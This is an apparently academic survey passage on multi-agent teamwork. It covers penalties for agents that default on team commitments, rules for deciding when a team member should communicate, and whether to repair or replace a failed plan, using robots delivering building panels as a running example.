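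When an agent defaulted, a free teammate took over its task and pay. If no teammate was free, the task went undone. Either way, all 60 agents split the cost to the team equally, and that cost was higher without a replacement. A defaulting agent therefore kept all of its outside income but paid only one-sixtieth of the cost. To discourage defaulting, Grosz and colleagues tried two penalties based on an agent's record.

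- **Ranking:** An agent's score starts at zero. At the end of each week, half of the old score carries over, and the agent loses 1 point for each default with a replacement and 5 for each default without one. The agent with the highest score gets the ten most valuable tasks of the next week, the second gets the next ten, and so on. SPIRE assigns the remaining tasks at random.
- **Discount:** The score *x* goes up by 1 for a default with a replacement and by 1.1 for one without, and again half carries over. For ten of its tasks each week, the agent receives only a fraction of the pay, 1.04 / (1 + e^((*x* − 5)/1.5)). An agent with a score of 2 keeps about 92 percent, and one with a score of 5 keeps 52 percent. A second factor, usually between 0.8 and 1, reflects the record of the whole team.

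An agent deciding on an offer adds up its income now and its expected future income, which it calculates as

*δ*/(1 − *δ*) × next week's expected income

Here *δ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent cares about the future. The future counts for two-thirds of a week's income if *δ* is 0.4, and for almost six weeks' income if *δ* is 0.85.

The agents could also care about their reputation in their own eyes, which the researchers measured in *brownie points*. An agent earns points by turning down an offer and loses them by defaulting. It earns the most when it turns down a valuable offer for the sake of a minor task. The points are invisible to teammates and don't affect pay, but an agent can give them some weight when deciding whether to default. Glass and Grosz (2003) explain that such agents sometimes act against their immediate interest because a society of them is better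 for all its members in the long term.

#### Which settings worked best?

Grosz and colleagues looked for the settings that gave agents the highest average income when all of them used the same settings. Under ranking, the best *δ* was 0.4, with brownie points making up 10 percent of the decision. Under the discount, the best *δ* was 0.85 with no brownie points. Agents that cared less about the future or their reputation defaulted so often that the shared costs outweighed their extra income. Those that cared more turned down too many good offers.

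The average income per agent, which includes outside jobs, tended to be somewhat higher under ranking. The team's own income, which counts only team tasks minus the cost of defaults, was higher under the discount because agents defaulted less. The comparison isn't quite even, since only the discount included a penalty for the team's overall record.

The discount lets an agent work out most of its penalty from its own record, whereas under ranking it has to guess how its teammates will behave. The discount also held up better when offers became more common. The table shows the percentage of offers with no available replacement.

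| Outside offers per 100 tasks | Ranking | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 5.15 | 1.98 |
| 50 | 25.45 | 3.79 |
| 75 | 47.81 | 5.56 |

Under ranking, agents' average income fell once there were 50 offers per 100 tasks, because so many tasks went undone. Under the discount, average income kept rising slightly. An agent included earlier defaults in the same week when it estimated its discount, so it accepted a smaller share of the offers when more arrived. It left those defaults out of its estimate under ranking.

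#### Free riders

An agent may do better by being less responsible than its teammates. Sullivan, Grosz and Kraus (2000), in *Intention Reconciliation by Collaborative Agents*, mixed less responsible agents (*δ* = 0.8) with more responsible ones (*δ* = 0.95) under the ranking policy. The less responsible agents defaulted more and earned more, partly because their teammates kept the shared costs down. The team's income from its own tasks rose with the number of more responsible agents. But agents can be too responsible, since those with a *δ* of 0.95 earned less than those with a *δ* of 0.8 even when everyone on a team had the same *δ*.

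These teams received a very large number of offers, about 75 for every 100 tasks. In one test with only 10 per 100 tasks, responsible agents seemed to earn more. When eleven-twelfths of the agents used brownie points, they earned 0.950 on a scale based on the top-ranked agent's tasks, and the rest earned 0.935. The later paper found this result misleading because the researchers had chosen the settings for a world with many offers. With settings suited to 30 offers per 100 tasks, the less responsible agents again earned slightly more than their teammates, although a whole team of them earned less than a whole team of responsible agents.

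Because the advantage was so small, Grosz and colleagues advise designers to use the settings that are best when everyone uses them. That is easy if one company owns all the robots. If A, B and C have different owners, each owner still has a small incentive to make its robot less reliable. The researchers also considered charging the defaulting agent the full cost. They expected this to stop nearly all defaults, which would help the team's income but significantly reduce the agents' individual incomes.

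SPIRE probably understates the harm leaving would do at the building site, where nobody can replace robot C and a missing panel delays the work that comes after it. In SPIRE, every agent could do every task, and each task needed only one agent and one time slot.

### Paying a fixed penalty to leave

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) studies self-interested parties that have a contract but no common goal. A *leveled commitment contract* sets a price for the work and a penalty for each party. Either party can cancel for any reason by paying its penalty to the other. A very high penalty makes the contract binding in practice, while a penalty of zero leaves hardly any commitment.

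The contract could instead list the events that release a party. But the parties may not foresee all the relevant events, and there may be too many combinations to list. Some events are visible to only one party, which may lie about them. If low charge released B from its duties, B could claim low charge whenever a better job came along. With a penalty, nobody has to check B's reasons for leaving.

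In one of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, a contractor needs a task done and a contractee can do it. Both expect another offer later. The contractor's other offer will cost between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, or 50 on average. The contractee's other offer will pay between 0 and 110, or 55 on average. They can't agree on a binding contract, because the contractee wants at least 55 and the contractor will pay at most 50.

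Now suppose the price is 52.5, and the penalty for canceling is 30 for the contractor and 20 for the contractee. The contractee decides first whether to cancel. If it stays, the contractor will cancel when its alternative costs less than 22.5, since 22.5 plus the 30 penalty equals the price. This happens 22.5 percent of the time. The contractor now pays 45.8 on average instead of 50, and the contractee receives 61.7 instead of 55. Both gain because each can take an unusually good offer and is compensated if the other does.

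Leveled commitment can also improve on a binding contract that both sides would accept. Sandholm and Lesser prove that it can do so whenever the contractor's alternative might cost less than the contractee's alternative pays on average, as long as the contractee's offers have an upper limit. There is a matching condition for the contractee.

#### Waiting for the other side to cancel

A contractee that answered honestly would cancel for any offer above 72.5, the price plus its penalty. But if it waits, the contractor may cancel first. The contractee would then be free to take its offer and would receive 30 as well. If its offer is *x*, the two choices are worth

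cancel: *x* − 20

wait: 0.225 × (*x* + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5

Canceling is better for the contractee only if the offer *x* is above 87.0. When the offer is between 72.5 and 87.0, the contractee keeps the contract, although canceling would make the two parties better off in total. Even with this strategic waiting, the pair gains 10.9 in total compared with having no contract. The gain would be 12.8 if the contractee canceled honestly, so waiting reduces it by about 15 percent.

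The party that decides last has no reason to wait for the other to cancel. The other has either canceled already, which frees the last party from the commitment, or decided not to. When both decide at the same time, both hold back from canceling. Sandholm and Lesser find that good decisions are easier to work out when the parties take turns, although the first to decide is then especially reluctant to cancel.

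A penalty set in advance can also be so low that a party leaves even though it gains less than the other loses. One cancellation may make others worthwhile, until agents repeatedly cancel and remake the same agreements. Sandholm and Lesser suggest penalties that rise over time. This would suit a team plan, since C can adjust to B's departure more easily at the start of the hour than near the end. An and Lesser (2011), in *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty*, consider letting the parties negotiate the penalties instead of having them imposed from outside, as in earlier work.

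### Promising a probability

Even if C knows B's penalty, it doesn't know how likely B is to pay it and leave. Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, raise this objection to leveled commitment and propose that agents promise a probability. For example, an agent might promise at least a 95 percent chance of finishing an analysis within two minutes, or a 50 percent chance of finishing it within one. A person given the first promise can plan to wait for the result, but with the second she might start on the analysis herself as a backup.

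A single outcome doesn't show whether an agent kept such a promise, so Durfee and Singh judge the agent by its decisions. It keeps its promise if it follows a policy that, at the time of the promise, could be expected to produce the result with at least the stated probability, even if bad luck then prevents the result.

In the main example, a robot can open a gate for a person with a switch that works 70 percent of the time. With one try, the robot can promise a 70 percent chance of opening the gate, and with two tries it can promise 91 percent. If the switch fails twice, the gate stays shut, but the robot has kept its promise.

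The robot may switch policies partway through, but only to a policy it could have chosen at the start. The new policy must include the actions the robot has already taken and reach the promised probability as calculated from the beginning. Durfee and Singh don't require the robot to reach that probability from its current position, because after some bad luck no policy could.

A promise can also allow for the chance that the robot will find something better to do. In a simpler version, the switch always works, but half the time a crowd is around it that the robot would rather avoid. The robot finds out whether the crowd is there after its first step. Going to the switch is worth 1.01 to the robot without a crowd and −5.01 with one, while turning away from the crowd is worth −0.81. The open gate is worth 3 to the person.

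| Policy | Robot's average | Person's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open the gate | −2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Open it only if there is no crowd | 0.10 | 1.50 | 1.60 |

The robot should therefore promise 50 percent. It can then turn away from a crowd without breaking its promise, and the person knows not to count on the gate. In the version with the unreliable switch, a robot using one planning method did best by promising about 75 percent when it had time for two tries. It could have promised more, but the weaker promise left it freer to change its route.

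The definition applies to both cooperative and self-interested agents, since it doesn't depend on why an agent made the promise. It assumes that the agent is right about what its actions can achieve and learns only how much it values the results. According to Durfee and Singh, handling agents that are wrong about what their actions can achieve is an open problem. For example, if B promised four panels and then finds that each trip uses twice the expected battery charge, its original policy may no longer be a serious attempt to deliver them. Enforcement is also difficult, because C can see that a panel is missing but not whether B made a bad choice or had bad luck.

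### Promises as goals for a planner

If a single planner directs the whole team, it can weigh the members' promises itself. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) distinguishes three kinds of replanning by what the planner tries to preserve.

- **Restart:** It ignores the old plan.
- **Similarity:** It keeps as many of the old actions as possible.
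- **Commitments:** It preserves the conditions that other agents rely on.

For the third kind, the planner treats each commitment as a *soft goal*, a goal it may leave unmet but is penalized for missing. Whatever upset the old plan may have made some commitments impossible to keep, so a planner that had to meet them all might find no possible plan. The researchers add a marker to the planning problem for each condition, such as a package having reached the packager. The marker becomes true when the new plan achieves the condition, and the planner tries to minimize the total penalty for markers that stay false.

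Talamadupula and colleagues compared the three kinds in a simulated warehouse, where forklifts and transports carried packages from shelves to packagers. Packages sometimes fell off, and vehicles broke down and needed a tow. The researchers ran the same planning program on 48 problems with up to 12 packages each, trying each problem in all three ways.

Restarting was faster by orders of magnitude. The similarity method preserved the most actions, but it generally broke the most commitments. It could keep many unimportant actions and drop the one a teammate was relying on. Because the situation had changed, an action it kept might also no longer fulfill the commitment.

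The two aims can conflict, as they do in the robots' plan. If B drops its fourth trip, the plan distance is only 1, but C never gets the panel. The fresh plan described earlier, in which A fetches both remaining panels while B charges, has a distance of 5, but C gets everything it was promised.

The experiment assumes a common goal, since one planner controlled every vehicle and none had interests of its own. The researchers also took the commitments from the old plan, not from promises anyone had made. For example, they counted every point at which a forklift held a package as a commitment. Breaking any commitment carried the same penalty of 1. The results are good evidence that similarity to the old plan is a poor substitute for keeping commitments, but they don't show how large the penalties should be.

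### What should B's departure cost?

The table applies these methods to the job offer at the start of the section. The gains are for the whole team, including B, so payments between robots cancel out.

| Rule | Price to B if A is free | Price to B if A is busy | When B leaves | Average gain per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding promise | Can't leave | Can't leave | Never | 0 |
| One-third of the team's cost | 10 | 30 | Always | 18 |
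| The same plus lost future income, *δ* = 0.4 | 13 | 38 | Always | 18 |
| The same plus lost future income, *δ* = 0.85 | 33 | 98 | Only if A is free | 24 |
| Fixed penalty of 42 | 42 | 42 | Always | 18 |
| Fixed penalty of 75 | 75 | 75 | Never | 0 |
| Promise that the panel will arrive with 95 percent probability | None | None | If A is free, and a quarter of the time if A is busy | 22.5 |
| Soft goals with penalties that match the team's cost | 30 | 90 | Only if A is free | 24 |

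The rows with lost future income follow SPIRE's ranking policy and assume that B loses 4 points a week if it defaults and A replaces it, and 12 if nobody does. For the 95 percent promise, B leaves as often as it is allowed to. A takes over in 80 percent of cases, so B has to fetch the panel itself in another 15 percent to keep the promise.

No fixed penalty produces the best result, even one equal to the team's average loss of 42, because the penalty has to depend on whether A can take over. SPIRE's ranking policy makes this distinction, since a member who defaults without a replacement loses five times as many points as one who defaults with a replacement. The discount barely makes it, with a ratio of 1.1 to 1. A leveled contract could set one penalty for when A is free and another for when A is busy.

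Strategic waiting could reduce the gain from the fixed penalty of 42. If B pays the penalty and leaves, it is 18 points better off. But suppose the site's owner might cancel the delivery and pay B the same penalty. B could then take the other job and gain 60 + 42 = 102 points. If B thinks the chance of this is above 18 percent, it will wait, even when A is free to take over.

The planner with soft goals matches the best policy, but only if it knows what the outside job is worth to B. A robot that shares the team's goal can report this value. A self-interested robot might exaggerate it to get away, so a team with several owners has more reason to charge for leaving than to ask its members how much they would gain.

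## When is it worth telling the team?

In Levesque and colleagues' theory, a member that finds that the goal is impossible has to make sure its teammates know, regardless of the drawbacks. But a radio message can reveal a helicopter's position, and a robot may have to stop work to send a message. Some messages also repeat what teammates have already seen.

Tambe built these costs into STEAM's teamwork rules. He pointed out that the theory requires mutual belief but not messages, so a pilot may stay silent when its teammates will probably find out anyway.

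### STEAM's rule

Suppose a pilot learns that a joint step is over, because the team has achieved it or no longer can. Its decision depends on four quantities:

- *v*, the value to the team of ending the step together
- *m*, the cost of miscoordination if some members carry on
- *u*, the probability that the others don't know
- *k*, the cost of a message

If the pilot sends a message and it arrives, everyone knows, and the team gets *v* − *k*. If the pilot stays silent, the team gets *v* with probability 1 − *u* and *v* − *m* with probability *u*, which averages *v* − *um*. The pilot should therefore speak when

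*u* × *m* > *k*

Suppose robot B's battery has failed and it can't fetch the fourth panel. There is a 0.6 probability that A and C don't know this. Miscoordination would lose the team 50 points, and sending a message would lose it 5. B should tell them, because the expected loss from staying silent is 0.6 × 50 = 30 points. B should stay silent only if the probability that they don't know is below 0.1, for instance because both robots are watching B.

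The helicopter pilots used the same comparison. In good visibility they didn't announce that they had reached a waypoint, because the others could see it too and little harm would follow if they missed it. They did announce enemy tanks on the route, because the others had probably seen them but the harm would be great if they hadn't. When only one pilot was left, *u* was zero, so that pilot sent nothing.

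A message also has to contain what teammates need for their next step. The designer specifies in STEAM which facts each step depends on. A pilot that calls off the flight plan because of tanks therefore adds the tanks' position and direction, so the company can plan a way around them. If the step involves only a subteam, the message goes only to that subteam.

STEAM uses rough estimates, rating probabilities and costs as low, medium or high. The designer supplies the costs. To estimate *u*, STEAM assumes that pilots in the same place can see the same things. This assumption is wrong for the attacker whose sensor failed at the waypoint, and silence is a mistake in that case.

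### When the failure is only probable

B often has to decide before it is sure that the plan has failed. If it calls off a plan that was still working, the team pays a *nuisance cost*, *n*. Let *f* be the probability that the failure is real. Silence then costs *fum* on average, while calling off the plan costs the message plus the nuisance of a possible false alarm. B should call off the plan when

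*f* × *u* × *m* > *k* + (1 − *f*) × *n*

If *f* is 0.2 and *n* is 10, the left side is 0.2 × 0.6 × 50 = 6 and the right side is 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 13, so B shouldn't call off the plan. With the other values unchanged, calling off the plan is better than silence only if B is more than 37.5 percent sure of failure.

Tambe added a weaker message that reports a threat to the plan without ending the plan. A threat message has no nuisance cost, but it helps the team slightly less than a definite report, say 0.5 points less. The table compares B's options.

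| Probability of failure | Cost of silence | Cost of calling off the plan | Cost of a warning | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 14 | 5.5 | Silence |
| 20% | 6 | 13 | 5.5 | Warning |
| 50% | 15 | 10 | 5.5 | Warning |
| 90% | 27 | 6 | 5.5 | Warning |
| 100% | 30 | 5 | 5.5 | Calling off the plan |

A warning is useful in a wide range of cases because it lets teammates prepare while the plan continues. For example, agent A could move closer to the store in case it has to fetch the last panel. The theory of joint commitment doesn't require such an early report.

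In STEAM, a pilot that fails in its own role sends a threat message, since the others may be able to manage without it. If any member can do the job, STEAM lowers its estimate of *f* as the team gets larger. For example, losing one attacker out of eight is a weaker threat than losing one out of two.

### Teams that always or rarely speak

Tambe compared three versions of a four-pilot attack company. One used STEAM's rule, one always communicated, and one communicated only when miscoordination would be very damaging. He ran them under six sets of conditions. In some, the pilots could overhear messages meant for their commander, or messages carried a higher penalty. In others, visibility was poor, or the company could choose to halt along the way.

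The team that used STEAM's rule completed its mission under all six conditions. It sent fewer messages when pilots could overhear the commander's orders or when messages cost more. It sent more when visibility was poor, because pilots could no longer assume their teammates had seen a waypoint. The team that always communicated also succeeded every time, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six pilots, its simulation could not run in real time on its single workstation.

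The team that rarely communicated failed its mission. Under normal conditions, it got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a message that STEAM rated as only moderately harmful to omit. When Tambe let the pilots overhear more, they reached the battle position but got stuck there.

In a second task, escorts met transport helicopters and protected them on the way to a landing zone. The team that rarely communicated succeeded with one or two messages, far fewer than the team using STEAM's rule. Tambe took this as a sign that STEAM still sent some unnecessary messages. But when he made the transports arrive late at the meeting point, the quiet team went wrong and the STEAM team didn't. A team can do without messages while everything goes to plan, so a test without surprises understates the risk of staying silent.

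### What would free messages change?

The helicopter tests compare three rules without showing how good the best possible rule would be. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) presents a mathematical model for working this out. At each step, every agent makes its own observation, may send a message, updates its beliefs and then acts. All agents share one reward. A message never raises the reward directly and may lower it, so it is worth sending only if it improves what the team does later. Mutual belief, too, has value in this model only if it improves what the team does later.

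If messages take no time or resources to send, no policy beats telling everyone everything. A team that shares everything can do exactly as well as any team that shares less, because each member can work out what its counterpart on the other team would have known and act as that counterpart would have acted. Sharing every observation also makes planning much easier, because the team can plan as if it were one agent with many sensors and limbs.

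Pynadath and Tambe measured the difference with complexity classes, which describe how fast the work needed to solve a problem can grow with its size. Algorithms can solve problems in P in polynomial time and can at least check proposed solutions to problems in NP that fast. Problems in PSPACE need only a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time. The hardest problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Each entry in the table means the problem is among the hardest in that class.

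| What the agents observe | Messages impossible or costly | Messages free |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole situation | P | P |
| Their observations together reveal the whole situation | NEXP | P |
| Even together, they may be unsure of the situation | NEXP | PSPACE |
| They observe nothing | NP | NP |

Messages make no difference in the first and last rows, because the agents have nothing to tell each other. In the middle rows, penalizing messages is enough to put the problem back in the hardest class. These classes describe how hard it is to find the best policy, not how well the team performs. For example, switching off every sensor would make planning easier, but the team would do worse.

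The general model is still in use. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) proves that a closely related model with a penalty for sending messages is equivalent to one in which agents sometimes cannot communicate.

### How close does STEAM come to the best choice?

Since a full solution is usually infeasible, Pynadath and Tambe also defined a *locally optimal* choice. When an agent first learns that the team has achieved a goal, it calculates the expected reward with and without a message at that moment, over every possible sequence of later events. STEAM's rule roughly approximates this calculation, using one fixed probability and one fixed penalty instead of all those sequences. The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, since even 10 states, 10 combined observations and 10 steps could produce 10^20 sequences.

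Pynadath and Tambe tested the rules on a small problem with two helicopters, an escort and a transport. An enemy radar stands somewhere on their route. The escort can destroy it, but the transport has to fly low, at half speed, until it knows the radar is gone. The transport may see the radar being destroyed. They varied the chance of this and the cost of a message, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The table shows how much expected reward each rule lost compared with the locally optimal choice.

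| Escort's rule | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never tell | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, with a low cost of miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, with a medium cost of miscoordination | 0.083 | 0.587 |

The always-tell rule represents Jennings's responsible agents, which had an advantage in his experiments. The rule kept that advantage in many versions of the helicopter problem, but staying silent worked better when sending a message carried a large penalty and the transport was likely to see the explosion.

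STEAM lost less than half as much as either fixed rule with the low setting, and about half as much with the medium one. Its remaining losses came from either always telling the transport or never telling it for a given message cost and visibility, when the better choice also depends on how far the transport still has to fly. Each unit of distance takes one step at normal speed and two steps flying low, so a message sent with nine units left can save nine steps, while one sent near the destination saves almost none.

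A search through all possible policies found one slightly better than the locally optimal choice, by 0.011 on average and at most 0.120. When the transport was likely to see the explosion, the escort waited one step and watched the transport. If the transport sped up, it had seen the explosion, and the escort sent no message. The escort sent one only if the transport was still flying slowly, although nobody had programmed it to infer its teammate's beliefs from its speed.

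The evidence comes from a single two-agent problem, so small that computing each locally optimal policy took under five seconds. The model also assumes every message arrives immediately, an assumption that matters most when the whole team has to switch plans together.

### Speaking only when it would change the team's action

STEAM needs a designer to say how much miscoordination would cost. Roth, Simmons and Veloso (2005), in *Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions*, let agents calculate the benefit of a message from the team's plan. (The first author is the roboticist Maayan Roth, not the philosopher Abraham Roth.) The plan lists the best joint action for every belief about the world, as if one agent controlled the whole team. Roth (2007), in *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams*, explains how separate agents can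 follow it:

1. Each agent lists everything the team might have observed so far, with probabilities. It uses only information that all members share, so every agent has the same list.
2. It finds the joint action with the highest expected reward over that list. The agents all find the same action, so they can't miscoordinate.
3. It removes the possibilities that contradict its own private observations and finds the best joint action again.
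4. If the action has changed and the gain in expected reward is more than the cost of a message, the agent broadcasts its observations. Otherwise it acts as if it hadn't made them.

Roth's main example has two agents facing two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. At each step, both agents can listen, and each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.7. They gain 20 points if both open the treasure door, lose 50 if both open the tiger's door, and lose 100 if they open different doors. They lose 2 points when both listen.

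Suppose one agent hears the tiger on the left. If it told its partner, the best joint action would still be to listen, so it stays silent. If it hears the tiger on the left again, opening the right-hand door becomes better, with an expected value of 34.2 against 32.8 for listening, so it sends its partner both observations. If the partner has heard the tiger on the right twice, it replies with those observations, the evidence cancels out, and they keep listening.

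Roth ran 20,000 six-step trials of this problem and did the same with three agents. In a third test, two agents shared a radio channel for ten steps. Each cell gives the average reward, with the average number of messages in parentheses.

| Problem | Tell everything at every step | Speak only if it changes the action | Speak at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, two agents | 7.14 (10.0) | 5.31 (1.8) | −2.18 (2.3) |
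| Tiger, three agents | −3.00 (15.0) | −4.93 (1.8) | −7.07 (2.8) |
| Shared radio channel | 5.23 (18.0) | 5.23 (7.6) | 5.26 (7.7) |

In the tiger problems, choosing when to communicate mattered a great deal, since teams that sent messages at random scored much lower. In the two-agent version, the selective team gave up 1.83 points and saved about eight messages, so it does better overall if the penalty per message is more than roughly 0.22 points. On the radio channel, random messages did just as well, so that test provides no evidence in favor of the method's timing.

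The selective team acts more slowly because neither agent can combine its evidence with its partner's until one of them speaks. Suppose each agent has heard the tiger on the left once. If they shared this, they would open the right-hand door immediately. But neither observation on its own changes the team's action, so both agents stay silent and listen again.

The list of possibilities also grows fast. In the tiger problem, it has four entries after one step, 16 after two and 4,096 after six, unless a message shortens it. Roth therefore tried keeping only a random sample of fixed size. A sample of 500 led to noticeably more mistakes than the full list, but a sample of 5,000 did almost as well.

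An agent can suggest an action instead of sending its observations. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024), agents send only these suggestions, and teammates rule out the beliefs that wouldn't have led to them. When suggestions rule out enough beliefs, the team does about as well as one with a central controller. If B suggests that A fetch the last panel, A can infer that something is wrong with B without being told about the battery.

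### Errors of looking one step ahead

In most practical methods, an agent considers only whether a message is worth sending now. In *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009) examined a simple version in which each agent assumes that no other agent will send a message and that there will be no later chance to send one. They found that these assumptions cause two kinds of error.

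The first mistake is to forget that a teammate may speak up. If Alice goes to the store while Bob starts cooking, an agent in Bob's place that made this mistake would keep phoning to ask whether the car had broken down or the store had run out of food. Bob doesn't need to, because Alice would call if something went wrong.

Becker and colleagues show how this can lower a team's score, using an example with two data-collecting rovers. Rover 1 finds one of two kinds of rock, each with a probability of 0.5. The team earns 12 points if rover 2 goes to the matching site and 2 points if it doesn't. Rover 2 already plans to go to the site that matches the first kind. If rover 1 finds the second kind, telling rover 2 is worth 10 points. But rover 2, not knowing what rover 1 has found, calculates that asking is worth 5 on average. When each message deducts 4.5 points, rover 2 always asks, and the team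 nets 7.5. When each message deducts 5, rover 2 waits for rover 1 to report, which rover 1 does only if it finds the second kind, and the team nets 9.5 on average. The larger deduction raises the team's score because it stops rover 2 from asking unnecessary questions.

Two agents can also count the same benefit twice. In another example, each agent has a good reason to speak, but if both speak, they do one point worse than a team that never communicates. If only one speaks, they do two points better. Becker and colleagues address this by choosing both agents' communication policies together, so that each policy accounts for when the other agent will speak.

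This makes silence informative, as it was for Overseer. If C knows that B would report a flat battery, C can take silence as a sign that the panel is on its way. But this fails if B can't send a message, as happened with the crashed scout.

The second error is to speak too early. A message that is worth sending now may be worth more if sent later. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it can't make the fourth trip, and it will find out when it reaches the store. Using the earlier figures, a warning now loses the team 5.5 points. If B waits, it has to send a message only half the time. Even if the late notice loses the team another 4 points when B can't make the trip, waiting loses 0.5 × (5 + 4) = 4.5 points on average. If the late notice would lose the team more than 6 points, B should warn the others now.

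Becker and colleagues combined both corrections and let agents look several steps ahead. On a six-step rover problem, their method did significantly better than the simple method. On a problem where two satellites had to scan a site at the same time, it did better except when messages were free or never useful. With no lookahead, the calculation took about 50 percent longer than the simple method's 11 seconds, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the number of steps. The agents still chose their physical actions as if they would never communicate again, so they could miss a plan that depended on a later message.

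### Event-triggered and learned messages

Control engineers face the same decision when many machines share a network. In *event-triggered communication*, a machine sends its state when something has changed enough, rather than at fixed intervals. *Multi-Agent Event-Triggered LQG Control under Shared Communication Constraints* (2026) chooses the machines' control actions and their messages together. It minimizes the sum of deviations from the desired state, control effort and a penalty for every message. It also limits how many machines can use the network at once. Under that limit, B's message may take the place of a more urgent one from A, an effect that STEAM's fixed *k* leaves out.

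In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), which studies teams that search an area together, an agent may report to its teammates when its uncertainty changes. The paper measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit for a belief split 50–50 between two places and about 0.47 bits for a 90–10 split. An agent that moves from the first belief to the second has learned something it can report. Teammates then give more weight to messages from agents with low entropy.

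This takes little computation, but it measures how much an agent has learned, not whether the news matters to anyone. An agent that goes from 90 percent sure of one place to 90 percent sure of the other has the same entropy as before, so a trigger that compares only entropy would miss a complete change of mind. The weighting is also risky, because an agent that is confident but wrong has the most influence.

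Other systems learn when to speak or what to say. *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints* (2026) describes a 2019 method in which an agent broadcasts only when its estimates of how good its actions are vary widely. This agent speaks when it is unsure what to do, whereas Roth's agents speak when they know something that would change the team's action. In *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026), a learned function turns each agent's observation into a message made of numbers, and a learned model uses the messages to predict the team's rewards. Designers no longer have to list the possible messages in advance, but a person reading the numbers can't easily tell what B has reported.

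For agents built on language models, the main drawback of sending a message may be the time it takes. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) models teams in which sending a message uses a step that the agent could have spent on physical work, and the message arrives one step later. The time lost then depends on what the sender is doing. B loses little by reporting while it waits at the store, but a report in the middle of a trip delays the panel.

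The best message may also depend on which teammate receives it. A needs to hear that there is still a panel in the store, while C only needs to know when it will arrive. *Receiver-Specific Interventional Valuation of Semantic Atoms for Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) divides what an agent knows into small pieces and selects pieces for each receiver by how much they would help the task, within the capacity of each link.

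## Should the old plan be repaired or replaced?

When robot B reports that it can't fetch the fourth panel, the team needs a plan that doesn't depend on B making that trip. It can repair the old plan by giving the trip to A, or it can replan from the present state. A repair isn't always easier to find than a new plan, even when most of the old plan still works, and the repaired plan may be worse than a new one.

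### Is a repair easier to find?

*Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) compares reusing an old plan with planning from scratch in a simple mathematical model. Each problem in the model has facts that can be true or false, actions with preconditions and effects, a starting state and a goal. Planning from scratch means finding a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Reuse means finding a plan that reaches the new goal while keeping at least a given number, *k*, of the steps from a plan for an earlier problem.

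If the new plan doesn't have to keep any steps of the old one (*k* = 0), reuse is the same problem as planning from scratch, so a method that made every reuse problem easy would also make every planning problem easy. Nebel and Koehler proved that in general both are among the hardest problems in PSPACE and may take exponential time. In the worst case, having an old plan isn't guaranteed to reduce the work of planning.

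Reusing the old plan can even be harder than planning from scratch. Nebel and Koehler found planning problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, but that become some of the hardest problems in NP when the new plan must keep a set number of old steps. This happens even if the old and new goals differ by a single fact. The robots might easily find some way to finish the building, but to find the way that keeps the most of their old plan, they may have to compare many combinations of steps. They also can't first work out the largest part worth keeping and then fill in the gaps, because working out that part is as hard as planning itself.

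The proof that reuse can be harder applies when the old steps must stay in order. Nebel and Koehler found no case where reuse was harder when they ignored the order, as plan distance does. They concluded that a planner should insist on keeping as many steps as possible only when those steps matter for their own sake, for instance when a plan fails during execution and the agent has already made commitments. Otherwise, it should treat the old plan as a source of hints.

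### Plan stability

A worst-case proof doesn't show how repair and replacement compare on ordinary problems. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues tested this in 2006 with a planner that could either start again or adapt its old plan. They used the term *plan stability* for how close the new plan is to the old one.

One of their test domains was DriverLog-Time, a timed delivery problem with drivers and trucks. Tewari reports that repair changed 8.9 percent of the actions in the first step of the original plan, while replanning changed 66.0 percent. Replanning sometimes kept only 15 to 20 percent of the original plan. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) reports that repair was also faster, and that its advantage grew with the size of the problem.

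These results are consistent with Nebel and Koehler's proof, because a repair program can accept the first nearby plan that works without showing that no closer plan exists. The team already has its old plan, so it also avoids searching a library for a suitable one, which Nebel and Koehler identified as another possible bottleneck.

Talamadupula and colleagues give three reasons for making few changes to a plan. Teammates that relied on the old plan need to hear about the changes, human supervisors may want an explanation, and the agent may have to check the new plan again if its model of the world is incomplete. The way to count changes depends on the reason. For teammates, Talamadupula and colleagues count only the actions that the new plan drops, since others may have relied on them. They also count added actions when the concern is supervisors.

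For the robots, the repaired plan has a plan distance of 2, and the fresh plan described earlier has a distance of 5. If only dropped actions count, the distances are 1 and 2. The repaired plan is closer to the old plan under both counts, but the gap is much smaller under the second. Neither count shows how much worse the repaired plan could be before the team should prefer the fresh one.

### How far does the damage spread?

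Tewari's model gives a rule for choosing between repair and replacement. It starts with the plan's remaining actions and the dependencies between them. When an action fails, every action that depends on it, directly or through others, may have to change too. The *effective depth* of the damage is the share of the remaining actions that the failure reaches in this way.

Suppose one action fails, and every action is equally likely to be the one. The average number of affected actions, including the failed one, is

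1 + *P*/*n*

where *n* is the number of remaining actions and *P* is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other.

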